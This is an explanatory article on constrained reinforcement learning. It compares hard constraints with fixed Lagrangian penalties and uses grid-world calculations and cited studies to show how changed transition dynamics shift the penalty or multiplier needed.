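# Constraints versus Lagrangian reward penalties under changed dynamics

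## Constraints, penalties and how they are inferred from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Designers often also want the agent to avoid certain situations. When they cannot specify those situations, they may let the agent learn from an expert who already avoids them. The agent can record what it learns as a constraint, which forbids a situation and leaves the agent to work out afresh in each environment how to obey. It can also record it as a penalty, a number subtracted from the reward for entering the situation, which the agent can still do whenever it gains more reward than the penalty removes. Constraints and penalties can lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the agent observed the expert, but to different behaviour in an environment where the same actions have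 different consequences.

### Decision processes with a constraint

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition dynamics P(s′|s,a), which are the probabilities of the next state s′ given the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them at every step. The discounted return of a policy is

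J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where E is the average over the trajectories that π produces under P. An optimal policy is one with the highest return. Since P determines which states a policy visits, the same policy can have different returns in two environments even if the reward function is the same in both.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s,a), never negative, and a budget ε. The expected discounted cost J(π, c) follows the same formula with c in place of r, and the problem becomes:

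maximise J(π, r) over all policies π, subject to J(π, c) ≤ ε.

A budget of zero makes this a hard constraint, so the policy may never take an action that has a cost. A positive budget makes it a soft constraint, so the agent may sometimes take costly actions as long as the discounted total cost stays within ε on average. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, considered only hard constraints, arguing that safety rules and physical limits are often hard. In practice they used a very small positive budget, because their neural network never outputs a cost of exactly zero and so no policy could have met a budget of zero.

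The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to fold the cost into the reward. The Lagrangian of the problem is

J(π, r) − λ( J(π, c) − ε ) = J(π, r − λc) + λε,

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a weight on the cost. For any fixed λ the term λε is a constant, so the best policy is simply the one that ordinary reinforcement learning would find for the reward r − λc. What remains is to find the right λ. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give a typical routine: train a policy on r − λc, measure its cost, raise λ if the cost exceeds the budget, lower it (though never below zero) if there is budget to spare, and train again.

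The learner therefore uses a weighted cost whether it stores the constraint or a fixed penalty. If it stores the constraint, it keeps c and ε and searches for λ again in each new environment. With a fixed penalty, it keeps only the product λc, where λ is the value that suited the source environment, in which the expert was observed.

### A shortcut through a hazard

For example, suppose an agent starts in one cell of a grid and earns 10 on entering a goal cell, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. A shortcut reaches the goal in two moves, entering a hazard cell h on the first. A detour takes four moves and passes through three harmless cells. In the source environment, every move succeeds.

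Reward on the first move is not discounted, so reaching the goal on move n is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is 9 by the shortcut and 7.29 by the detour. The reward includes no penalty for entering h, so an agent that maximised reward alone would go through it, but the expert takes the detour.

Suppose entering h has a cost of 1 and every other move has a cost of 0. The shortcut enters h on the first move, so its discounted cost is 1.

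| Route | Return J(π, r) | Cost J(π, c) | Return if h costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 9 | 1 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Detour | 7.29 | 0 | 7.29 |

A hard constraint on this cost, "never enter h", rules out the shortcut and leaves the detour as the best route. A penalty of 2 for entering h allows both routes but lowers the shortcut's value from 9 to 7, below the detour's 7.29. Both rules explain the expert's behaviour perfectly, and no number of further demonstrations from this start, with this reward and these dynamics, could distinguish them. A penalty of 1 would not explain the behaviour, because the shortcut would still be worth 8, more than the detour.

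Under a soft constraint with a budget of 0.2, an agent could take the shortcut one time in five, with an expected cost of 0.2 and an average return of 7.632. An expert who maximises reward but never enters h is therefore acting as if the budget were zero.

### Inferring rewards and constraints

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objective a given control law optimises, and to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who extended the question to Markov decision processes in 2000. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits all behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. IRL methods therefore need a further principle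 to choose among reward functions. The maximum-entropy principle, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced to the field in 2008, treats the expert as noisily optimal. In a deterministic environment, this means that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) starts from a known reward and looks for the constraint that the expert obeyed while pursuing it. The evidence is reward that the expert could have earned but didn't. Chou, Berenson and Ozay used this evidence in 2018 by sampling trajectories that earn more than the demonstrated ones and looking for a constraint that would rule them out. Scobee and Sastry added a way to rank candidate constraints, and much of the later work builds on it.

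They applied the maximum-entropy model to trajectories that the constraint allows, and gave the rest a probability of zero. Each exclusion makes the remaining trajectories more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that excludes the trajectories with the highest total probability under an unconstrained agent, without excluding anything the expert did. In the grid above, if the shortcut and the detour are the only routes, their weights are e⁹ and e⁷·²⁹, and an unconstrained agent takes the detour about 15% of the time. The probability of ten detours in a row is then about seven in a billion, but it rises to one if h is forbidden.

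Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time, on states, actions or features of the environment, and stops when the next one would hardly improve the fit. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, it recovered some of the true constraints but missed a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left, because an agent heading for the goal would almost never make such a move. Avoidance is evidence of a constraint only where the agent would otherwise have had a reason to violate it. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle from their paths, though it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three others by mistake.

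This method needed a finite list of states and a known model of the dynamics. In 2021, Anwar and colleagues removed both requirements by training a neural network to predict whether an action in a given state is allowed. They named the problem ICRL. In their example, a lion is on the lower of two bridges but is missing from the simulator in which the learner trains. The expert takes the longer route over the upper bridge, and the learner has to infer from this that something is wrong with the lower one.

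Kim and colleagues put this family of methods into a single formula. Writing π_E for the expert's policy, they look for

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

The method consists of three nested searches. The innermost trains a policy π on the reward r − λc, with the cost function c and its weight λ held fixed. The middle search adjusts λ, raising it as long as the learner incurs more cost than the expert, whose own cost serves as the budget. The outermost search changes c, assigning cost to what the learner does and the expert does not.

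In the grid, the search might start with no cost anywhere. The learner takes the shortcut and the expert does not, so the outermost search places a cost of 1 on h. λ then rises from zero. If it rises by 0.5 each round, the shortcut is worth 8.5, then 8, then 7.5, and the learner keeps taking it. At λ = 2 the shortcut is worth 7, the learner switches to the detour, and its cost falls to the expert's level of zero, so λ stops rising. With steps of 0.6, λ would have stopped at 1.8. The "2" in "h costs 2" therefore depends partly on the values of the two routes in the source environment and partly on the step size, whereas the location of h depends on neither.

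Nested searches are slow and unstable, since each change to the cost function requires a new search over λ, and each change to λ requires more training. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that the search over λ is unnecessary for broad classes of cost functions, because a learned cost can absorb its own multiplier, which turns the problem into ordinary IRL.

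### Why the reward is usually given

Nearly all of this work assumes that the learner knows the reward, mainly because the data cannot determine both the reward and the constraint. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different pairs of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. In the grid, an expert who valued the first cell of the detour at 2 would collect 9.29 by taking the detour and prefer it to the shortcut's 9, even if there were no hazard. The detour is evidence of something wrong with h only because the learner knows that the goal is the sole source of reward.

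There is also a practical argument from Anwar and colleagues, who observe that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing those other things", and that the "do this" part is often easy to write down. Designers struggle to list the other things. In an example from the benchmark paper, human drivers settle on a speed limit and a minimum gap to the next car according to traffic, weather and social norms, and few could state the rule they follow. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating the rewards as observable and the constraints and costs as hidden.

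Even when the reward is known, more than one constraint can explain the expert's behaviour. In the grid, "never leave the detour" explains it as well as "never enter h" does, but it would be a poor rule elsewhere. Scobee and Sastry guard against such rules by adding as few constraints as they can. Kim and colleagues instead observe experts performing several tasks with different rewards in the same environment. Their method assumes that the dynamics and the constraint are the same for every task, as when a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A cell that an expert crosses in one task therefore cannot be forbidden in another.

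### What may change in a new environment

People infer constraints largely to reuse them. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope of finding safe policies for new tasks and, potentially, under different dynamics. Early results were encouraging. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from Ant, a simulated walking robot that had to stay out of part of its track, and imposed it on the same robot with two legs disabled and on a differently built robot with another reward. Both new agents reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the agents earned less reward than ones trained with no constraint. In these trials the learner enforced the inferred constraint by solving for a new policy and a new multiplier, so the trials did not test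 a fixed penalty.

A target environment, the new one where the learner uses what it has stored, may differ from the source in reward, dynamics or both. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows for both, and for a change in the true cost as well. A change in reward alone can make a stored penalty ineffective. If the reward at the goal in the grid were 20 instead of 10, the shortcut would be worth 18 − 2 = 16 and the detour 14.58, so a learner that had stored a penalty of 2 for entering h would walk through the hazard. A learner that had stored "never enter h" would still take the detour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with two paths whose rewards move apart.

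IRL researchers are also studying how to infer rewards that transfer when the dynamics change. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose which dynamics to observe an expert under, so that the inferred reward will carry over to others. In the grid, a change of dynamics means that P′ replaces P, while the goal still gives a reward of 10 and h is still the hazard. The floor may become slippery, so that a move sometimes ends in the wrong cell, or the detour may take more steps. Such changes alter the value of each route, and therefore the size of the penalty needed to keep a learner out of h.

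## How large a penalty must be to enforce a hard constraint

A penalty enforces a hard constraint only if breaking the constraint never gives the agent a higher return than obeying it. In the grid, the shortcut has a return of 9 and the detour 7.29, so the penalty for entering h must reduce the agent's return by at least 1.71.

### The exactness threshold

Let π_safe be the policy with the highest return among those that never incur any cost, and let w be the weight on the cost. The penalty leaves the return of π_safe at J(π_safe, r). A violating policy π, meaning one with J(π, c) > 0, ends up with J(π, r) − w J(π, c). The safe policy is at least as good as π if

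w ≥ [ J(π, r) − J(π_safe, r) ] / J(π, c).

The right-hand side is the extra reward that π collects per unit of cost. The weight has to satisfy this condition for every violating policy at once, so the smallest adequate weight is

w*(P) = the largest value of [ J(π, r) − J(π_safe, r) ] / J(π, c) over all violating policies π,

or zero if no violating policy earns more than π_safe. This is the exactness threshold. Above it, every optimal policy for the reward r − wc obeys the constraint. Below it, some violating policy beats every safe one. At the threshold itself, a safe policy and a violating one may tie.

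The threshold is finite if the environment has finitely many states and actions and at least one safe policy. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, and a randomized policy cannot have a higher ratio than the best of them. In the grid, for example, taking the shortcut one time in five gains 0.342 for a cost of 0.2, which is again 1.71 per unit of cost.

In optimisation theory, a penalty is exact if the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning machine-learning models, gives a short general proof that a penalty on violations is exact once its weight exceeds the optimal multiplier, assuming that a suitable finite multiplier exists. The result applies to a hard constraint because any cost violates it, whereas a positive budget permits some cost.

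Every term in the formula for w* depends on the dynamics P, which determine how soon and how often a policy reaches rewards and incurs cost, and which policies are safe. Two environments with the same reward and cost functions can therefore need very different weights.

### A slower detour

Suppose the learner has stored a penalty of 2 for entering h and now moves to a target environment where the detour is slow. Each of the detour's first three moves succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The rewards, the hazard and the shortcut are unchanged.

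In the source, each of these moves multiplied the value of the goal by 0.9. Now, after each one-step attempt, the agent has either moved on or has to try again, so the new factor d satisfies d = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5d), which gives d = 0.45/0.55, or 0.818. The detour is now worth 10 × 0.818³ = 5.48, and the exactness threshold rises from 1.71 to 9 − 5.48 = 3.52. With the stored penalty, the shortcut is worth 7, more than the detour, so the agent walks through the hazard.

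A learner that had stored the constraint would take the detour. If it enforced the constraint by raising λ in steps of 0.5, it would stop at 4, because at 3.5 the shortcut is still worth 5.5, more than the detour. The stored penalty fails long before the detour becomes this slow. Once moves succeed less than about 88% of the time, the detour is worth less than 7 and the penalty no longer deters the learner from taking the shortcut.

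Other changes to the dynamics also shift the threshold. In the third row below, the floor carries the agent past one of the detour's cells, so the detour takes three moves. In the fourth row, the shortcut's first move ends in h with probability 1/5 and otherwise in a harmless cell that is also one move from the goal.

| Dynamics | Return of shortcut | Cost of shortcut | Return of detour | Threshold w* | Route with a penalty of 2 |
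|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 9 | 1 | 7.29 | 1.71 | Detour |
| Slow detour | 9 | 1 | 5.48 | 3.52 | Shortcut |
| Fast detour | 9 | 1 | 8.10 | 0.90 | Detour |
| Shortcut rarely meets h | 9 | 0.2 | 7.29 | 8.55 | Shortcut |

The last row requires a larger penalty even though the shortcut has become safer. A hard constraint forbids even a small chance of entering h. The agent now incurs the penalty only one time in five, so the penalty has to be five times as large to cancel the same gain in reward.

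### When failure comes long after the mistake

In the grid, the harm comes in the same step as the choice that causes it, but in other settings it often comes later. For example, a speeding car's collision with a pedestrian may become unavoidable some time before it happens. If the designer penalises only the collision, discounting weakens the penalty at the moment when the driver could still have braked. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty ten steps away counts for about 35% of its size.

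In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out how large a penalty must be to enforce a hard constraint. They start from a failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened, and subtract a penalty p once, when the agent enters it. There are also states outside the failure set from which no action can prevent failure. Control theorists use the term "backward reachable tube" of the failure set for all the states from which the agent can no longer prevent failure.

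The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the dynamics are deterministic and that the agent starts from a state where it can still stay safe. It also assumes a limit T_f on the number of steps between the point where failure becomes inevitable and the failure itself. Under these assumptions, a finite penalty always suffices. In discrete time, any p above

p* = [ R_U (1 − γ^(T_f+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^(T_f)

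is large enough. Here R_U is the highest reward per step once failure is inevitable. R_out is the highest reward for an action that fails to keep the agent safe, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that does. V_min is the lowest value of the best safe policy, over all the states where safety is still possible.

The bracket compares the most an agent could earn before failing with the least it could earn by staying safe, and dividing by γ^(T_f) compensates for the discounting of a penalty that arrives only at failure. Changing the dynamics can change T_f, V_min and the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. Raising p further above p* changes neither the optimal policy nor its value, because a safe policy never incurs the penalty.

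One of the paper's examples shows how strongly the required penalty depends on the delay. A robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, and then it breaks. If only the speed of the fall changes, the smallest adequate penalty under the settings in the paper's plots is about 4.4 for a fall lasting one unit of time, 13.7 for two and 39 for three. The general formula gives the exact threshold in this example, but elsewhere it may overstate the penalty needed.

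The size of the penalty needed also depends on how the reward is designed. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that had to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the desired orbit and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough. When they instead rewarded every position near that orbit, at any speed, the satellite could earn reward in states where failure was already inevitable, and the penalty had to be 111. They advise penalising the earliest sign of inevitable failure rather than the failure itself.

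Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a simpler condition. They also assume deterministic dynamics and a limit H on the number of steps before an inevitable failure. After the failure, the agent stays in the unsafe state and loses C at every step for ever. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the best that an unsafe action can lead to is H steps at r_max followed by endless losses:

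[ r_max (1 − γ^H) − C γ^H ] / (1 − γ).

An agent that stays safe gets at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

The table gives the result for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. Its last column converts the endless loss of C per step into an equivalent one-time penalty at failure, C/(1 − γ).

| Steps to inevitable failure, H | Sufficient C, per step | Equivalent single penalty |
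|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 72 |

Thomas and colleagues point out that, for a car, H is at most the time it takes to stop. Braking takes longer on ice than on a dry road, so H is larger on ice and the same reward needs a larger penalty. A designer who set C to 1 for a road where H is 5 would have no guarantee on a road where H is 20. The agent might still be safe, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes the worst case, in which the unsafe route earns the highest possible reward until the crash and the safe route earns the lowest.

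Their algorithm recalculates C during training from the rewards the agent has observed, but the designer has to choose H. In their tests on simulated robots, they tried H values of 5 and 10 and settled on 10. The penalty for a safety violation in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also depends on an assumed limit on the number of steps before the violation. Such a penalty carries over to a new environment only if the limit still holds there.

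### Estimating the penalty in each environment

An agent can also estimate the penalty from its own experience, which avoids having to choose H in advance. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, studied tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible, so their definition still applies when accidents make some risk unavoidable. They proposed a penalty of

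(R_max − R_min) × D / C,

or the size of the worst ordinary reward if that is larger. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. D is the diameter of the environment, the longest expected time to an ending under any policy that is certain to reach one. C here stands for controllability, which measures how much a change of policy alters the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as outcomes become random. D and C both depend on the dynamics, so a larger or less controllable environment needs a larger penalty.

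The 2023 paper presented this formula as the exact threshold. *ROSARL*, a later poster by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), replaced it with a lower and an upper bound. It also reported that calculating the smallest adequate penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method that works in general.

Their practical algorithm is much simpler. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. In the grid, where estimated values would range from 0 to 10, the penalty would be 10, enough for every row of the first table. But this rule leaves out controllability. If the shortcut met h only one time in ten, the threshold would be 17.1, so a penalty of 10 would be too small.

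Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid with a lava cell, where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's choice. They varied the probability of these slips from 0 to 0.5. As slips became more common, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but it also fell into the lava more often because it started right next to the lava cell. In a harder simulated navigation task, the algorithm failed much less often than two methods that limited cost directly, but it also earned less reward. In another task, with one large hazard, the amount of slipping made little difference.

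*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek et al., 2026) uses the same difference between the highest and lowest values, and reports safe policies in complex simulated control tasks without any extra settings to tune. Such an agent could carry its list of unsafe states from one environment to the next, but it would have to learn the penalty again in the target environment and may enter unsafe states while doing so.

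### Making the penalty very large

Because the search over λ stops once the learner behaves as safely as the expert, a learned penalty tends to be only just large enough for the source environment. The demonstrations set no upper limit on the penalty, so an obvious remedy is to store a much larger one.

If the penalty for entering h were 1,000, the agent would take the detour in every row of the first table. The penalty would not reduce its return, because the agent would never incur it. *Safe Value Functions* covers this case, proving that a very large fixed penalty has the same effect as the constraint when an agent can be certain of staying safe.

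No fixed penalty is large enough for all dynamics. If the shortcut meets h with probability q, the threshold is 1.71/q, which exceeds 1,000 once q falls below about 0.0017. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves that, for a single decision, a large enough penalty guarantees a permitted choice if the agent's competing values have a known bound, but no fixed penalty does if those values can grow without limit.

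An infinite penalty removes the need to choose a number, as long as a safe policy exists. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training language models to reason within a cost limit, shows that an optimal policy whose value stays finite as the penalty goes to infinity has zero probability of incurring it. If every policy has some probability of violating the constraint, they all have a value of minus infinity, so a policy with a small risk scores the same as one with a large risk.

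These guarantees also assume that the agent always takes the best action. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead use entropy regularisation, a bonus for varied choices that leads the agent to give every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty is exact for such an agent, although a large enough one makes unsafe actions as rare as the designer likes. Under the maximum-entropy model, an agent in the source grid would take the shortcut 43% of the time with a penalty of 2 and about once in 4,000 times with a penalty of 10. A designer can remove the remaining risk by having the trained agent always take its most probable action, which is safe once the penalty passes a finite threshold.

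A more serious problem arises when the agent cannot be sure of staying safe while doing its task. Suppose the detour's first move slips into h one time in a hundred, after which the agent continues to the goal. The detour is then worth 7.31 before any penalty and has an expected cost of 0.01. Suppose the agent can also stand still forever and earn nothing. With a penalty of 100, the detour is worth 6.31 and the agent takes it. With a penalty of 1,000, it is worth −2.69 and the agent never moves. The stored penalty of 2 would have worked better than 1,000, because the agent would still prefer the detour to the shortcut.

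The very large penalty enforces the hard constraint here. Standing still is the only policy that never enters h, and the exactness threshold is 7.31/0.01 = 731. A learner that enforced "never enter h" as a constraint with a budget of zero would also stand still, so the cause is the requirement of zero risk, whether a constraint or a penalty imposes it. However, a learner that stores the constraint can be given a small positive budget. Massiani and colleagues expected this difficulty. Where disturbances make it impossible to guarantee safety, they expected penalties for failure to make the agent perform worse and recommended limiting risk instead.

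Very large penalties can also hinder training, even when a safe and useful policy exists. An agent that is still exploring breaks the constraint often, and heavy penalties may teach it to avoid trying anything. *RLVP* (2026) combines penalties for forbidden steps with a reward for the outcome. When the outcome reward was removed, task success fell to zero in every run. This is an extreme case, but a penalty much larger than the reward comes close to it. In the lava grid, larger penalties lengthened training. Massiani and colleagues warn that they can also make learning numerically unstable when a neural network estimates the values.

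Methods that enforce a constraint directly have similar problems. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes an agent trained with constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits expected cost. As the limit was tightened, the agent failed less often but became more cautious, and at a limit of 0.01 it learned not to move. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) notes that algorithms that keep adjusting the multiplier can swing between unsafe and overcautious behaviour, because the multiplier reacts late to changes in the policy. Fixed penalties avoid this delay, but the same paper notes that they need careful tuning. *Safe Value Functions* cites a benchmark in which penalty methods did better than constrained policy optimisation on simulated safety tasks.

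Massiani and colleagues consider it reasonable to train with the smallest sufficient penalty, although their theory allows any larger one. A designer who follows this advice in a new environment needs at least a rough estimate of w*(P′), the threshold under the new dynamics.

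## How the optimal multiplier shifts when some cost is allowed

Under a hard constraint, a penalty that is larger than necessary usually does no harm. With a positive budget, the agent exceeds the budget if the weight on the cost is too low and gives up reward it could have earned within the budget if the weight is too high. The designer therefore needs one particular weight, the optimal multiplier, and its value depends on the dynamics.

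### The constrained problem as a linear programme

A policy's return is a complicated function of its action probabilities, because a change of action in one state alters how often the agent visits the others. The problem becomes simpler if the policy is described by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

μ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

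Many papers multiply the occupancy measure μ(s,a) by 1 − γ so that it sums to one. Without that factor, J(π, r) is the sum of r(s,a) μ(s,a) over all states and actions, and J(π, c) is the same sum with c in place of r. The constraint is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, though not in the policy, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey.

An agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there, so μ has to satisfy a flow equation for every state s′:

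Σₐ μ(s′,a) = ν₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a),

where ν₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. Any non-negative μ that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recover that policy by dividing μ(s,a) by the total for state s. The constrained problem then becomes a linear programme:

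maximise Σ r(s,a) μ(s,a), subject to Σ c(s,a) μ(s,a) ≤ ε, μ ≥ 0 and the flow equations.

Through the flow equations, the dynamics P determine which occupancy measures are possible. A new environment can therefore change this set even if the reward, cost and budget stay the same. If the cost depends on which state the agent enters, P also affects c(s,a), which is then an average over next states.

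In the grid, let x be the occupancy of the shortcut's first move, which is also the expected number of visits to h. In the source, the flow equation gives the move from h to the goal an occupancy of 0.9x, and that move earns 10. The detour takes the remaining 1 − x, and its last move has an occupancy of 0.9³ × (1 − x). The linear programme reduces to

maximise 9x + 7.29(1 − x) = 7.29 + 1.71x, subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x ≤ ε.

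With a budget of 0.2, the best choice is x = 0.2, with a return of 7.632. In the target environment, where the detour is slow, each slow move has two terms in the flow equations, 0.45 for moving on and 0.45 for staying put, instead of a single 0.9. The objective becomes 5.48 + 3.52x, and the best return with the same budget is 6.18.

### The multiplier as the value of extra budget

Let V(ε) be the best return the agent can achieve with a cost budget of ε. In the source grid, V(ε) = 7.29 + 1.71ε until ε reaches 1, where the agent can take the shortcut every time and more budget no longer helps. The optimal multiplier is the slope of V, which is the extra return per unit of extra budget. If an agent's penalty per unit of cost, λ, is below this slope, the agent exceeds the budget, and if λ is above the slope, it uses too little of the budget.

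The Lagrangian dual finds this price. For a given λ, let

d(λ) = max over π of J(π, r − λc) + λε.

This is never less than V(ε), because the agent could always choose the policy that solves the constrained problem. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. With a budget of 0.2 in the source grid,

d(λ) = max(9 − λ, 7.29) + 0.2λ,

which is 9 at λ = 0, 8.2 at λ = 1, 7.632 at λ = 1.71 and 7.89 at λ = 3. The minimum is at 1.71, and it equals the best constrained return exactly.

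The match between the two values is called strong duality, or a zero duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that it holds if rewards are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The proof uses the fact that a weighted average of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy. With a budget halfway between two others, an agent can therefore achieve at least the average of their best returns. This makes V concave, so extra budget raises the best return by less as the budget grows.

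When a neural network represents the policy, a gap can remain. Paternain and colleagues showed that this gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error, and that the bound grows as the multiplier increases or the discount factor approaches 1. They also tested the method on a grid with two bridges, where the shorter route crossed an unsafe bridge that the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each λ, and closed more slowly when they took a single learning step between updates of λ. The agent learned to cross the safe bridge in both cases.

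At a budget of zero, the dual function in the source grid is max(9 − λ, 7.29). It falls until λ reaches 1.71 and is flat from there on, so every multiplier from 1.71 upward is optimal. Likewise, in any finite problem that has a safe policy and no entropy bonus or similar term, every weight from the exactness threshold upward is an optimal multiplier at a budget of zero. But for any budget between 0 and 1 in the source grid, 1.71 is the only optimal multiplier.

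In larger problems, researchers can estimate the slope of V by training agents with many fixed multipliers. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, testing 25 values between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight simulated robot tasks. The best multiplier varied greatly from task to task, and the slope also varied within a task. In one navigation task, raising the cost limit from 10 to 25 increased the return of the best fixed multiplier from 5.8 to 23.8, but in another it increased only from 43.4 to 45.2. The tasks differ in their rewards and layouts as well as their dynamics, so these results show how sensitive the multiplier is but don't isolate the effect of the dynamics.

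### The same budget under different dynamics

Suppose a learner stores the weight 1.71, which is optimal in the source for a budget of 0.2, and uses it in a target environment. The table compares four sets of dynamics under the same budget. In the third row, the move out of h succeeds only half the time. This reduces the shortcut's return to 8.18 but adds no cost, because only entering h has a cost. In the last row, the shortcut passes through h one time in five, as in the earlier example.

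| Dynamics | Best return within budget | Optimal multiplier | Choice with weight 1.71 | Resulting cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 7.63 | 1.71 | Tie | 0 to 1 |
| Slow detour | 6.18 | 3.52 | Always shortcut | 1 |
| Slow exit from h | 7.47 | 0.89 | Always detour | 0 |
| Shortcut rarely meets h | 9 | 0 to 8.55 | Always shortcut | 0.2 |

With the slow detour, the shortcut is worth 7.29 under the stored weight and the detour 5.48, so the agent always takes the shortcut and visits h five times as often as the budget allows. With the slow exit, the shortcut is worth only 0.89 more than the detour before the penalty. The penalty is larger than that and reduces the shortcut's value to 6.47, so the agent never takes it. This is safe, but it leaves the budget unused and lowers the return by about 0.18.

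The dynamics in the last row required a penalty of at least 8.55 when the constraint was hard, the highest in the earlier table. With a budget of 0.2, no penalty is needed, because the agent can take this shortcut every time without breaking the constraint. The stored weight happens to give the right behaviour.

Good weights depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent usually does not know, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the reasons why weights are hard to choose. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues similarly that, in training neural networks generally, a penalty weight that works for one network or task may fail for another, whereas a constraint level is part of the problem's specification and is easier to carry over. In one of its examples, a designer wanted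 a network with half of its parameters set to zero and had to train it seven times to find a suitable weight. The paper does not discuss changes in transition dynamics, but its reasoning applies there too, since a weight fixes the rate of exchange between reward and cost, while the amount of cost that results depends on the environment.

This argument assumes that the budget should stay the same. Sometimes the penalty per visit should stay the same instead. If each visit to h did damage worth 1.71, an agent facing the slow detour would be right to take the shortcut every time, and holding it to 0.2 visits would be a mistake. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, limiting their case to non-negotiable requirements and allowing that penalties may suit softer preferences. As with a hard constraint, demonstrations from one environment may not reveal which kind of rule the expert follows. An expert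 who takes the shortcut one time in five could be obeying a budget of 0.2, or could penalize each visit by 1.71 and be indifferent between the routes.

### Why the correct multiplier may not give the right policy

Even in the source environment, the optimal multiplier does not determine the agent's policy. At a weight of 1.71, both routes are worth 7.29, and so is every mixture of them. These mixtures include the constrained optimum, which takes the shortcut one time in five, but also a policy that takes it every time. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could learn either.

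Ties of this kind are normal. A Markov decision process without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, meaning one that never randomises. With constraints, the agent often has to randomise, and a mixture of policies can maximise the Lagrangian only if every policy in the mixture scores equally well on it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too, including some that break the constraint.

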